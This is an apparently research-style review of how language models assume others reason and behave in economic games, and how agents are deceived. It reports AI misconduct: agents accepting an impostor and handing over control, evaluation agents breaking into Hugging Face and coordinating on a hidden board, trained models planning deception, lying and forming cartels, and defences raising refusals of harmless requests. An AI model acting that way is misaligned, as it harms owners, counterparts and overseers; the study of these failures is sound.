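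Some older models erred in the other direction. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that language model agents reasoned at levels 0 to 1, lower than people do. GPT-3.5 Turbo's guess of 50 in Kim's study is another example.

### Predicting people's choices

The clearest evidence that models overestimate people's rationality comes from predictions of how people choose between gambles. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The standard rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value.

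When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule (1 would be a perfect match), while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual choices, so they were informative but followed the rule much too closely. Without step-by-step reasoning, their correlation with the rule was only 0.28, because GPT-4o's answers were erratic. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions came closer to people's actual choices than when they asked it about people.

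These models all date from 2024 or earlier. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared newer models with people playing economic games on the platform MobLab. It measured the average distance a model's choices would have to move to match the distribution of people's choices. For first guesses in the guessing game, this distance was 34.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.5 for GPT-5.4, but 19.1 for Claude Opus 5 and 18.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

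If people's guesses averaged 35, a model that always guessed 0 would have a distance of about 35, so the two OpenAI models were probably guessing close to 0. This may not reflect what they assume about people, because the instructions mentioned only "other players" and didn't say they were human. Claude and Gemini had smaller distances, which may come partly from a lack of variety in their guesses. People's guesses vary widely, so a model that always gave the same sensible number would still be some distance from them.

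Two other results from Huang and colleagues suggest that the newer models can predict people better than their first guesses imply. In one test, the models saw a single group's averages from earlier rounds before they guessed. The distances then fell to between 9.0 and 9.7 for all four models, and the large difference between them disappeared. Part of the fall may have come from people's own guesses, which tend to drop and bunch together with experience.

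In the other test, Huang and colleagues asked models to describe directly how a population of people would behave. Across nine tasks from economic games, GPT-5.6 Sol's average distance from people's actual behavior was 24.9 when it made the choices itself and 6.5 when it described the population. For Claude Opus 5, the distances were 26.7 and 8.9. Inferring these models' beliefs about people from how the models themselves play would therefore make those beliefs seem much less accurate than they are.

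Knowing how people behave doesn't guarantee winning. When models were given the earlier averages and asked to beat the recorded human players, the best models, including the older GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions, while GPT-5.4 won 8%. Huang and colleagues don't report how often a player would win by chance, which depends on group size, so 17% could be better or worse than an average person would do.

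### Acting on a correct belief

A model can also identify its opponent correctly and then choose the wrong reply. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) examined beliefs and actions separately in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. Published discussions of the guessing game are so common that a model may remember the answer, so they altered three known games and built a fourth in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action.

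In one of them, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who requests exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly 1 less gets 8. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player requests 68, and so on, down to 50 at level 10.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the instructions conveyed the opponent's level, each model came within one level of the correct action at least 80% of the time in every game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right in only about half of the trials. Its individual steps were correct, but it often stopped one level short.

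The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least random opponents, the share of exactly correct actions depended heavily on the game:

| Game | Exactly correct when told the level | Exactly correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Request game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player request game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
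| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The models also tended to over-reason against an opponent that didn't reason at all. Their written reasoning predicted its move correctly, but they then went several steps past the best reply. Against the deepest reasoner, they took too few steps. In the request game, they usually predicted correctly that it would ask for 52, but they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, when 50 would have earned more. Correcting the models' assumptions wouldn't have helped in either case, because they went wrong in choosing a reply.

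Teo argues that models may retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then stick to it. In a ten-round game where players put money into a common pot, people contribute less over time, but Qwen 2.5 models contributed the same amount or more. This is only weak evidence that the models can't revise their beliefs, because each model played with copies of itself, which didn't contribute less over time either. The models were also small and are now old.

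### When is the error exploitable?

In the request game, a model that misjudges the other player's reasoning lowers its own payoff without raising the other player's. If the opponent asks for 70, the best reply is 68, which earns 92 with the bonus. A model that reasons three steps too far and asks for 62 gets only 62, but the opponent gets 70 either way. The loss is much smaller against the deepest reasoner, where asking for 70 instead of 50 earns 70 instead of 74, and again the opponent's payoff doesn't change.

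The guessing game has a fixed prize, so one player's loss is another's gain. If a model guesses too low in a large group, someone else wins the prize, but the winner may know nothing about the model. In the two-player version, anyone who knows that a model will guess above 0 can beat it by guessing 0. This weakness comes from poor reasoning, because no assumption about the opponent could justify the model's guess.

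A counterpart that deliberately plays badly can exploit a model that assumes everyone is trying to win. Suppose a model guesses 0 in a three-player game where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the other two players are fully rational and act separately, they also guess 0, and all three split the prize equally. But if those two have secretly agreed to share any winnings, one can guess 100 and the other 29. The average is then 43 and the winning number is about 28.7, so the player who guessed 29 takes the whole prize.

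Bluffing can exploit a similar assumption in bargaining. In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, models inferred people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences closely matched those of people (a correlation of 0.97), and both treated the choices as rational. Suppose a buyer's agent offers 70 for a lens, and a seller who would accept 60 refuses. If the agent assumes that sellers accept any profitable offer, it will conclude that this seller's minimum is above 70. If it then offers 85, the seller gains an extra 15 by having refused 70.

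None of these studies of language models included an opponent that made bad moves on purpose. Jeary and Turrini's poker agent did face one, and it protected itself by tracking the opponent's mistakes rather than assuming the opponent was rational or foolish.

### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

Colonel Blotto is a zero-sum game in which players divide a fixed budget among several contests. In the version used in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No single division beats all the others, so a player has to anticipate what opponents will do.

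The researchers held three tournaments in which every entry played every other. The first had 205 entries from people. The second added entries from several language models, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models. People took all of the top ten places each time. In the third tournament, they won slightly more states per match on average than the models did (4.63 compared with 4.37). Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest averages among the models.

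The models often used simple templates. In 27% of their entries in the third tournament, compared with 7% of people's, only one state received more than 11 trips, as happens when a player divides the trips almost evenly. Nearly half of the people made more than 11 trips to exactly five states, compared with 19% of the models. These five-state entries did best when they also included a few trips to each of the other four states, where a few could be enough to win.

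An opponent who expects an even split can easily exploit it. Making 12 trips to eight states and 4 to the ninth wins at least seven states. Entries with more than 11 trips in eight states won an average of 4.4 states a match when only people took part. That average rose to about 5.5 in the third tournament, probably because of the models' even splits. But the tournament counted matches, not states, and the few people who submitted these entries didn't earn significantly more points than those with only one state above 11 trips.

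An even split in Blotto is also a strange choice for a player that expects rational opponents, because a small adjustment defeats it. In the guessing game, models of the same generation guessed low, as if they expected sophisticated opponents. The models may therefore have no single assumption about how well others reason that carries over from one game to another. The guessing game has a famous solution, while Blotto mainly has round numbers that are tempting to choose. Dagaev and colleagues attribute the models' poor results to such templates and note that different instructions might have changed the results.

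### What people assume about language models

People also form assumptions about how well language models reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%.

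Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks were especially likely to guess 0.

The lower guesses may partly reflect practice, because all the students played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the average difference falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

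The students who expected rational opponents were wrong, because the two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both chosen 50. The mistake didn't hurt these students, since any guess below 50 wins against two players who both guess 50. In a larger group it could have made them lose, because a guess of 0 loses against four or more models that all guess 50.

The belief may also have become more accurate since then. Thirteen of the 28 models in Kim's study typically guessed 0 against AI opponents, but most of those thirteen guessed about 20 against humans. A person playing against such a model therefore has to consider whether the model assumes its opponent is a human or an AI.

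People don't always treat models differently from human opponents. In the Blotto tournaments, participants could submit a new strategy each time, but they changed very little when models joined. The share who made more than 11 trips to exactly five states was 55% in the first tournament, 50% in the second and 48% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that people based their choices on the rules of the game and treated the models much like human competitors. The participants' success against the models therefore probably didn't depend on predicting how a model would play.

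## How honest and well-meaning do language models assume others to be?

Language models differ in how honest and well-meaning they assume strangers to be. When asked how much money a stranger will return, GPT-4.1 predicts about as much as people actually return, while some newer models predict less. But models' stated expectations often can't explain how they act. Much of what looks like misplaced trust may come from a tendency to cooperate or help, or from a failure to check.

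### What models expect a stranger to return

In the trust game, whatever the first player sends to the second is tripled, so the first player gains only if the second returns more than a third of what they receive. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) asked 20 models what share they expected a second player to return.

The researchers showed each model the results of five past exchanges and asked it to predict the next one. They used that prediction to generate five new exchanges and repeated the process 30 times, starting from nine return rates between 10% and 90%. Five exchanges give only limited information, so the influence of the starting rate fades and the predictions settle around the model's own expectation.

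In a meta-analysis of trust games between people, second players returned 37.2% on average. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human distribution, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast expected less. A small difference could matter because the human average is only 4 percentage points above the break-even rate. A model maximizing its expected earnings should send money if it expects 37% back but not if it expects 32%.

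GPT-4.1 may have been recalling published experiments, since the models were told to imagine that they were behavioural economists. An agent that receives an offer from an unknown seller may not use its knowledge of those experiments. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's expectations with how much it returned as the second player, which tests its own trustworthiness but doesn't show whether it would trust anyone else.

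### Training a model to expect exploitation

If a model's expectations drive its behaviour, changing them should change how it acts. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained copies of the model on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. In one copy's documents, most users want to help others, while in another's, most want to exploit others. The documents otherwise covered the same tasks and settings.

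The copies then played a trust game with $10. The copy trained on documents about exploiters predicted that a stranger with no record would return less money, and sent less, than the copy trained on documents about helpers. A small share of these documents was enough to change stated beliefs. When documents about exploiters made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the view of users in those documents 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

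Other results don't fit a simple path from expectation to action:

- After seeing an AI user's record of ten fair exchanges, both copies expected about $15 back if they sent $10. The trusting copy sent about $8.60, but the suspicious copy sent only $3.70.
- After seeing a person's record of ten exploitative exchanges, the suspicious copy sent $0.08. When a random device with the same record controlled the return, it sent $7.19. The records gave it the same reason to expect a loss, so it seems to have objected to being exploited by a person.
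- In a repeat with another model, OLMo, the trusting copy expected slightly less back than the suspicious one ($12.60 compared with $13.20) but sent more ($3.40 compared with $1.10).

The trusting copy of Qwen sent nothing to a person after seeing three exploitative exchanges, but sent $4.30 after seeing ten. More evidence of the same kind shouldn't make a stranger look more honest, so a generous prior can't explain the increase. Kumar and colleagues warn that sending money doesn't by itself prove trust, in models or in people.

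### First moves and reactions in repeated games

In a repeated game, the opening move shows what a model does before it has any evidence about its counterpart. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, recorded the play of 25 models in 38 games. Three of them show how widely the models differed in games such as the prisoner's dilemma:

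| How often the model cooperated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first of ten rounds | 99–100% | 87% | under 3% |
| After the counterpart cooperated | 93% | 78% | 2% |
| After the counterpart defected | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| In the last round | 57% | 0% | under 3% |

The comparison is rough because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, facing each strategy once in each game, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. All three now have successors.

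These opening moves are weak evidence of what the models believe about their counterparts. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent should open with cooperation if it sees even a 6% chance that its counterpart is the trigger type described earlier rather than a constant defector. Claude could therefore have a very low opinion of strangers and still open with cooperation. GPT-5 Nano may have opened with defection because it was extremely pessimistic, but a pessimist should become more cooperative after meeting a cooperative counterpart, and GPT-5 Nano hardly did. It seems to have treated each round as a separate game, in which defection always gives a higher payoff.

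Expecting the counterpart to cooperate can't explain Claude's cooperation in the last round either, because defecting against a cooperator scores higher. Affonso suggests that training taught Claude to value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. In either case, a counterpart that cooperates until the last round and then defects, as Gemini 3 Pro did, would gain 2 whenever Claude still cooperated. Affonso's experiments never paired the two models.

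Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated less than 3% of the time right after a defection. But a model playing tit-for-tat would also defect then. The test of a grudge is whether the model resumes cooperating once the other side does. A clearer report of a grudge concerns GPT-4, an older model. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Akata and co-authors found GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after one bad interaction.

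When models bargained with one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of what was available, regardless of how often they cooperated in these games. A seller therefore can't infer from a purchasing agent's friendly opening that it will pay a high price.

An agent's default can also change when its owner upgrades to a newer model. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. An approach that a counterpart had learned for exploiting one version might fail against the next, or work better.

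Even the language of the instructions can matter. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had older models, including GPT-4o, play repeated games in English and Vietnamese. In one, a public goods game, each of three players either kept 10 points or contributed them to a pool, which was multiplied and shared among the players. Contributing the points left a player 6.3 points worse off than keeping them when the multiplier was 1.1, but only 0.3 points worse off when it was 2.9.

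In the study's games, cooperation depended on the incentives and tended to fall towards the end. The language sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model. A model might assume that Vietnamese speakers behave differently from English speakers, but it may also have learned different habits from the text in each language.

### Do models believe what others announce?

Shi and colleagues tested three models in games where five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then chose one. Making an announcement did not reduce an agent's payoff, and agents did not have to do what they had announced.

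The clearest differences appeared in the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner scores 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. If only one orders an expensive meal, that diner scores 6.8 and the others score 1.8. Whatever the others order, a diner scores more with the expensive meal, and always at least 2.

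Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well with copies of itself and badly with other models:

| Group | Llama's average score | Other models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | 2.99 | no other models |
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

In the mixed groups, Llama ordered cheap meals when the other models announced that they would, and the others then ordered expensive ones. Llama's scores in these groups were well below its security value of 2, the score it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, and the other models gained from its losses. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treated announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude didn't.

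Misplaced belief alone doesn't explain a cheap order. As in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating never gives a player a better result in a single round, whatever it believes about the others. Believing the announcements would lead Llama to order cheaply only if it also valued the group's result or hoped to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

Second, the all-Llama groups did the opposite. Their members announced expensive meals and then almost always ordered cheap ones, so they weren't taking one another's announcements at face value. A habit of ordering cheap meals doesn't fully explain the results either. If the other models in the mixed groups always ordered expensive meals, the scores imply that Llama ordered cheap ones only about 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, so it was responding to its companions in some way. Researchers could test its trust more directly by controlling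 what the others announce.

In games that mixed GPT and Claude, the models also became more honest without becoming more cooperative. At first, both announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they announced their expensive orders truthfully. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they still scored 2 every round.

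How honest a model was depended on the game, so an agent that judged a model by one game could be badly wrong about it in another. In groups of its own copies, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma but only 15% in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 62%, depending on the game.

Models may also be poor at detecting lies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find hidden deceivers through conversation. The deceivers won 70% of the games between models, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another test, when one persuasive adversary joined a debate among models, the group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage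 points, and more than 30% of its members moved towards a false answer.

Reid and colleagues attribute the deceivers' wins partly to a trained disposition to cooperate. But the deceivers could also win because they lie well or the other players reason badly, so these results don't show how honest the models assumed the speakers to be.

### Believing who someone claims to be

Agents with real accounts and files face the more basic question of whether the person giving them instructions is their owner. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an exercise from February 2026 in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and could use email, files and the chat platform Discord. The set-up didn't follow the security recommendations for the agents' software, and the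 researchers looked for failures but didn't measure how often they occurred.

In one test, a researcher set their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the account wasn't the owner's and refused again. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative control.

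The exchange in the private channel is better evidence of a baseline assumption, because the agent had only a name and a tone of voice to judge by. It acted as if anyone using the owner's name was the owner. But it may have had no view on how common impostors are and just lacked a routine for checking.

In a different test, a researcher emailed two agents running on Claude, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had stolen the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe the email, but for a poor reason. They then asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation. A thief in control of that account would also have claimed to be the owner, so the reply was not evidence either way. The agents were right only because they had trusted the established account from the start.

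Another agent gave in to pressure, although it was not deceived about who was speaking. It had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, called each remedy inadequate and demanded more. The agent removed the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and began refusing to answer other people.

The agent had in fact named the researcher without permission, so it didn't need a false belief to act as if it were obliged to respond. Shapira and colleagues attribute its behavior to training that makes models helpful and responsive to distress. When the owner told the agent it could stay, it agreed at once. A rule limiting what strangers can ask for might have protected the agent better than trusting them less.

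### Deferring to fellow agents

Agents may also copy one another without judging whether the others are trustworthy. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They set up a hidden message board, where they shared ways to break in. In its written reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

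OpenAI believes that the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. Following another agent's instructions would usually have been the right thing to do during training, so the deference looks more like a habit than a considered belief that the other agents meant well.

The incident is weak evidence about how deferential agents are in ordinary use. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. Anderson also notes that the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The other agents' example may have encouraged them to do something they were already inclined to do.

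### The cost of making agents suspicious

Developers can tell agents to be more suspicious so that they refuse harmful requests, but the agents may then refuse legitimate ones too. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents using OpenAI models from 2024. They sent one agent instructions to sabotage the laboratory, then watched whether the others spread the instructions or carried them out.

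The researchers tried to protect the agents either by adding a general warning to each agent's instructions or by giving each agent a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request. Without a defence, the laboratory escaped sabotage in 76.7% of simulations. The best defence, a memory of refusing the request and warning the other agents, raised this to 90%, and the other three raised it to between 83% and 88%. With 180 simulations for each defence, the best one prevented only four more attacks than the next best, so their order could easily be due to chance.

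Peigné and colleagues then gave the agents harmless but unusual instructions. The defences tended to make agents reject more of these, although the effect varied between models. Whether the protection is worth the extra refusals depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence stops 13 more attacks in every 100, but also makes agents refuse 10 more harmless requests in every 100. If one request in 100 is an attack, the agents will refuse about 76 more harmless requests for each extra attack they stop. That may be acceptable in a chemistry laboratory but not in an office.

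Suspicion doesn't always protect a model from misuse, either. Kumar and colleagues gave their trained copies of Qwen a set of harmless and malicious requests. The suspicious copy saw bad intent in 78% of the harmless requests, while no other copy did so in more than 2%. It helped less than the original model with harmless requests (0.79 versus 0.87, on a scale where 1 means full assistance) but more with malicious ones (0.27 versus 0.03).

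The suspicious copy also exploited others. Kumar and colleagues placed it in a simulated fishery with four copies of the original model. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit. The five agents could therefore each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. The suspicious copy caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and none of its 15 groups kept the fishery going for the full year. With the trusting copy in its place, 14 of 15 groups did.

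In every run, the suspicious copy's private notes for the first month included a plan to mislead the other agents. It may have taken more because it expected the others to do the same, or it may have learned to imitate the exploiters it had read about. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the training changed much more about the model than its expectations of others.

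Training against exploitation may have had a similar side effect on Claude. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to separate training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which had neither kind of training, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This differs from the punitiveness Taylor asks about, because the customers and competitors Claude harmed may have done nothing wrong.

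### Replacing assumptions with evidence

Accurate assumptions about strangers matter less if an agent can check who they are and how they have behaved. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown counterpart may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. Their reason is that trust based on behaviour takes several interactions to build, and a hostile counterpart can behave well until the stakes are high.

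This advice is less pessimistic than maximin play, because the agent can still deal with strangers. Its owner can limit how much it spends, require a person to approve large purchases and prevent it from following instructions hidden in a seller's messages. A cooling-off period gives the owner time to cancel a bad deal. These measures protect agents that trust too readily as well as those that reason badly, but they also slow agents down and limit what they can do.

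Reid and colleagues also recommend linking each agent to a verified person or organisation. In the lens market, the buyer's agent could then check whether a seller's agent represents the business it names. Agents could use cryptography to prove specific claims, such as that they can pay, without revealing their account balances. A shared record of past deals could show whether the seller usually delivers what it promises.

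Records of this kind depend on reliable identities. Otherwise, a seller could create many false customers to praise it (a Sybil attack). Suppose a good review is twice as likely for an honest seller as for a cheat. Ten independent good reviews would then multiply the odds that the seller is honest by 1,024. If the seller wrote all ten itself, they should hardly change the odds. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of nearly 90 each.

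Linking agents to their owners would let a reputation system count all the reviews from one owner as a single opinion, and would make it harder for a cheat to return under a new name. But no authority can require every agent on the open internet to have a verified identity, and people who run their own agents may have nobody to issue one. Checking official documents for every owner would be difficult on a large scale. An honest newcomer would also have no track record, so buyers who insisted on one would turn it away.

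Even a reliable identity proves only who is responsible for an agent. Reid and colleagues cite Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise purchases made by an AI agent. It can help a merchant confirm that a cardholder authorised the agent, but the agent still has to judge whether the lens is sound.

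## How can an AI agent's baseline assumptions and their effect be measured?

A single cooperative act is compatible with almost any baseline assumption. A purchasing agent that pays a stranger in advance may do so because it trusts the stranger, is generous, habitually accepts offers or misunderstands the terms. To measure the assumption, researchers need situations in which the agent would behave differently depending on which of these explanations is correct.

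Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) made one such comparison in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, using models that are now old. In the trust game, GPT-4 played 53 invented characters with $10 each and sent $6.90 on average. It sent $6.30 when the other player couldn't return anything, so the hope of getting money back seems to explain very little of what it sent. People in an earlier experiment sent $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 when nothing could be returned, so their expectations mattered more. Judged by the trust game alone, GPT-4 would have looked slightly more trusting than people.

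### Why classic games can mislead

In the Cooperative AI Foundation article that links baseline assumptions to exploitability, Tilli gives several reasons to doubt experiments with classic games. The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in language models' training data, so they may repeat a familiar answer. Their choices can change with wording that doesn't affect the payoffs. They may also recognise the game as a test and behave differently, which is more likely when the situation is unlike their ordinary use.

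Tilli also argues that apparent cooperation may reflect incompetence. If an agent isn't good at pursuing its goals, its failure to take advantage of others is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do. More complex games don't solve this problem, because they make it harder to tell cooperativeness from reasoning ability. These objections apply to most of the experiments on language models described earlier.

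Tilli proposes using some studies to measure how far an agent has a particular property, and others to measure how that property affects the outcomes of interactions. Researchers could measure one property with many different tasks, which would make it easier to separate the property from reasoning ability and the effects of wording. Some of these tasks could also be hard for the agent to recognise as tests. Simulations of whole interactions would still be useful for checking whether the measured properties predict what happens.

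Tilli is unsure how much this approach depends on defining the properties correctly. The definition matters a great deal for baseline assumptions, because people underestimate how many strangers will return money but tend to believe what strangers tell them. A single score for "trust in strangers" would obscure that difference. To be useful, a measurement must be defined for a specific kind of counterpart, property and situation, such as whether an unknown seller's description of a lens is true.

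### Asking for probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the agent what proportion of unknown sellers are honest. But its answer may have little to do with how it acts. The agent may repeat a published figure, or its training may have taught it to sound more cautious or more confident than it acts.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check whether a model's actions match the probabilities it states. They gave models cases from four areas of medicine and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. They then asked the same model to choose an action for the same patient in a separate conversation, because stating a probability first could influence the choice.

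If the stated probability is the belief behind the model's choices, it should include everything the model knows that bears on the decision. Suppose a model reads sellers' listings and gives each of 200 sellers a 60% chance of being honest. It buys from 100 of them, of whom 75 turn out to be honest, and refuses the other 100, of whom 45 are honest. The model's choices reflect information that its stated probability left out.

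The model's choices should also follow its stated probability, so that it buys at least as often when it gives a higher probability that the seller is honest. Both conditions are necessary. A model that states random numbers and buys at random would meet the first, because its purchases would give no information about the sellers.

Researchers can use these tests without knowing how the model values gains and losses. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' choices contained information missing from their stated probabilities, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use stated beliefs, although the task was diagnosing patients, which doesn't involve a counterpart who might cheat.

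A baseline assumption is what the model expects when it has no evidence, but the tests compare many cases in which it has different evidence. A model could therefore pass the tests on detailed listings and still give a meaningless number for a seller it knows nothing about.

### Changing only the description of the counterpart

Researchers can also keep a game the same and change only what they tell the agent about its counterpart. Kim did this in the guessing game, where many models guessed much lower against AI opponents than against humans. Xie and colleagues did it in the trust game, where GPT-4 sent $0.55 more to a woman and $0.21 less to a man than to a player whose gender wasn't mentioned. Vicuna-33b sent $0.40 more when told the other player was human and $0.84 less when told it was an AI.

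These differences could come from beliefs or preferences. GPT-4 may have expected women to return more money, or it may have been more willing to give money to women. Running the same comparison in a game where recipients can't return money would help separate the two. Suppose an agent sends $7 to humans and $5 to AI agents in the trust game. If it also sends humans $2 more in the game without returns, a preference for humans can explain the whole difference. If it sends both the same amount in that game, it probably expects humans to return more in the trust game.

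The method shows how the agent's assumptions about two kinds of counterpart differ, but not what either assumption is. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) describes the second player to the model as one of three types, each with a different limit on how much it will return, and asks the model how much it would send. To estimate an assumption, a researcher could compare these amounts with what the model sends to a player it knows nothing about. If it sends $2 to a player who returns little, $8 to one who returns a lot and $7 to a stranger, it seems to expect the stranger to be more like the generous player.

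This is only a rough guide, because the amount sent may not rise steadily with the expected return. The model may also infer more from the descriptions than the researcher intended. For example, if it reads about a selfish player, it may conclude that the experiment is about punishing selfishness.

### Inferring a belief from choices

A researcher can get a more exact estimate from the agent's choices by varying the gain and the loss, which changes the trust threshold. For example, if the gain and the loss always add up to 10, a gain of 9 and a loss of 1 give a threshold of 0.1, and a gain of 1 and a loss of 9 give a threshold of 0.9.

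The researcher offers the agent deals with thresholds throughout this range and finds the threshold above which it stops accepting. An agent that accepts every deal with a threshold up to 0.7 and refuses those above it acts as if 70% of strangers are honest. The researcher makes each offer in a new conversation so that the agent can't learn from earlier deals. Because language models often give different answers to the same question, the researcher repeats each offer and looks for the threshold at which the agent accepts half the time.

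The pattern of choices can also show that an agent isn't acting on a single fixed belief. No fixed probability can explain an agent that deals at a threshold of 0.2, refuses at 0.4 and deals again at 0.6. An agent that deals even at 0.9 may be almost certain that strangers are honest, or it may accept every offer out of habit. To distinguish these, the researcher can include deals that lose money whether or not the counterpart is honest. An agent that accepts those is confused, very generous or acting out of habit.

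The counterpart's payoffs should stay the same throughout. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an earlier experiment in which Snijders and Keren varied the payoffs in a similar way with people. Both the trust threshold and the amount the other player could gain by betrayal strongly affected whether people trusted. If cheating becomes more profitable as the agent's possible loss rises, a sensible agent will expect more cheating, so its belief will change during the measurement.

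Generosity can make an agent seem more trusting than it is. Suppose the counterpart gains 3 points from an honest deal and 7 from cheating, and the agent values each of those points as much as 0.3 points of its own. If this agent believes that about 56% of strangers are honest, it will stop dealing at a threshold of 0.7, the same as a selfish agent that believes 70% are honest.

Attitudes to risk can also distort the estimate. To correct for them, the researcher can offer the same gains and losses in a lottery with known odds and find the lowest chance of winning that the agent will accept. An agent that dislikes risk might give these results:

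| Gain | Loss | Trust threshold | Deals with a stranger? | Lowest chance of winning it accepts in a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 15% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | yes | 62% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | half the time | 80% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | no | 95% |

The agent is undecided about dealing with a stranger when it could gain 3 or lose 7. It is also undecided about a lottery with the same stakes and an 80% chance of winning. If it treats strangers and lotteries alike, it must believe that 80% of strangers are honest, not the 70% at which the expected gain and loss would be equal.

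### What the lottery leaves mixed in

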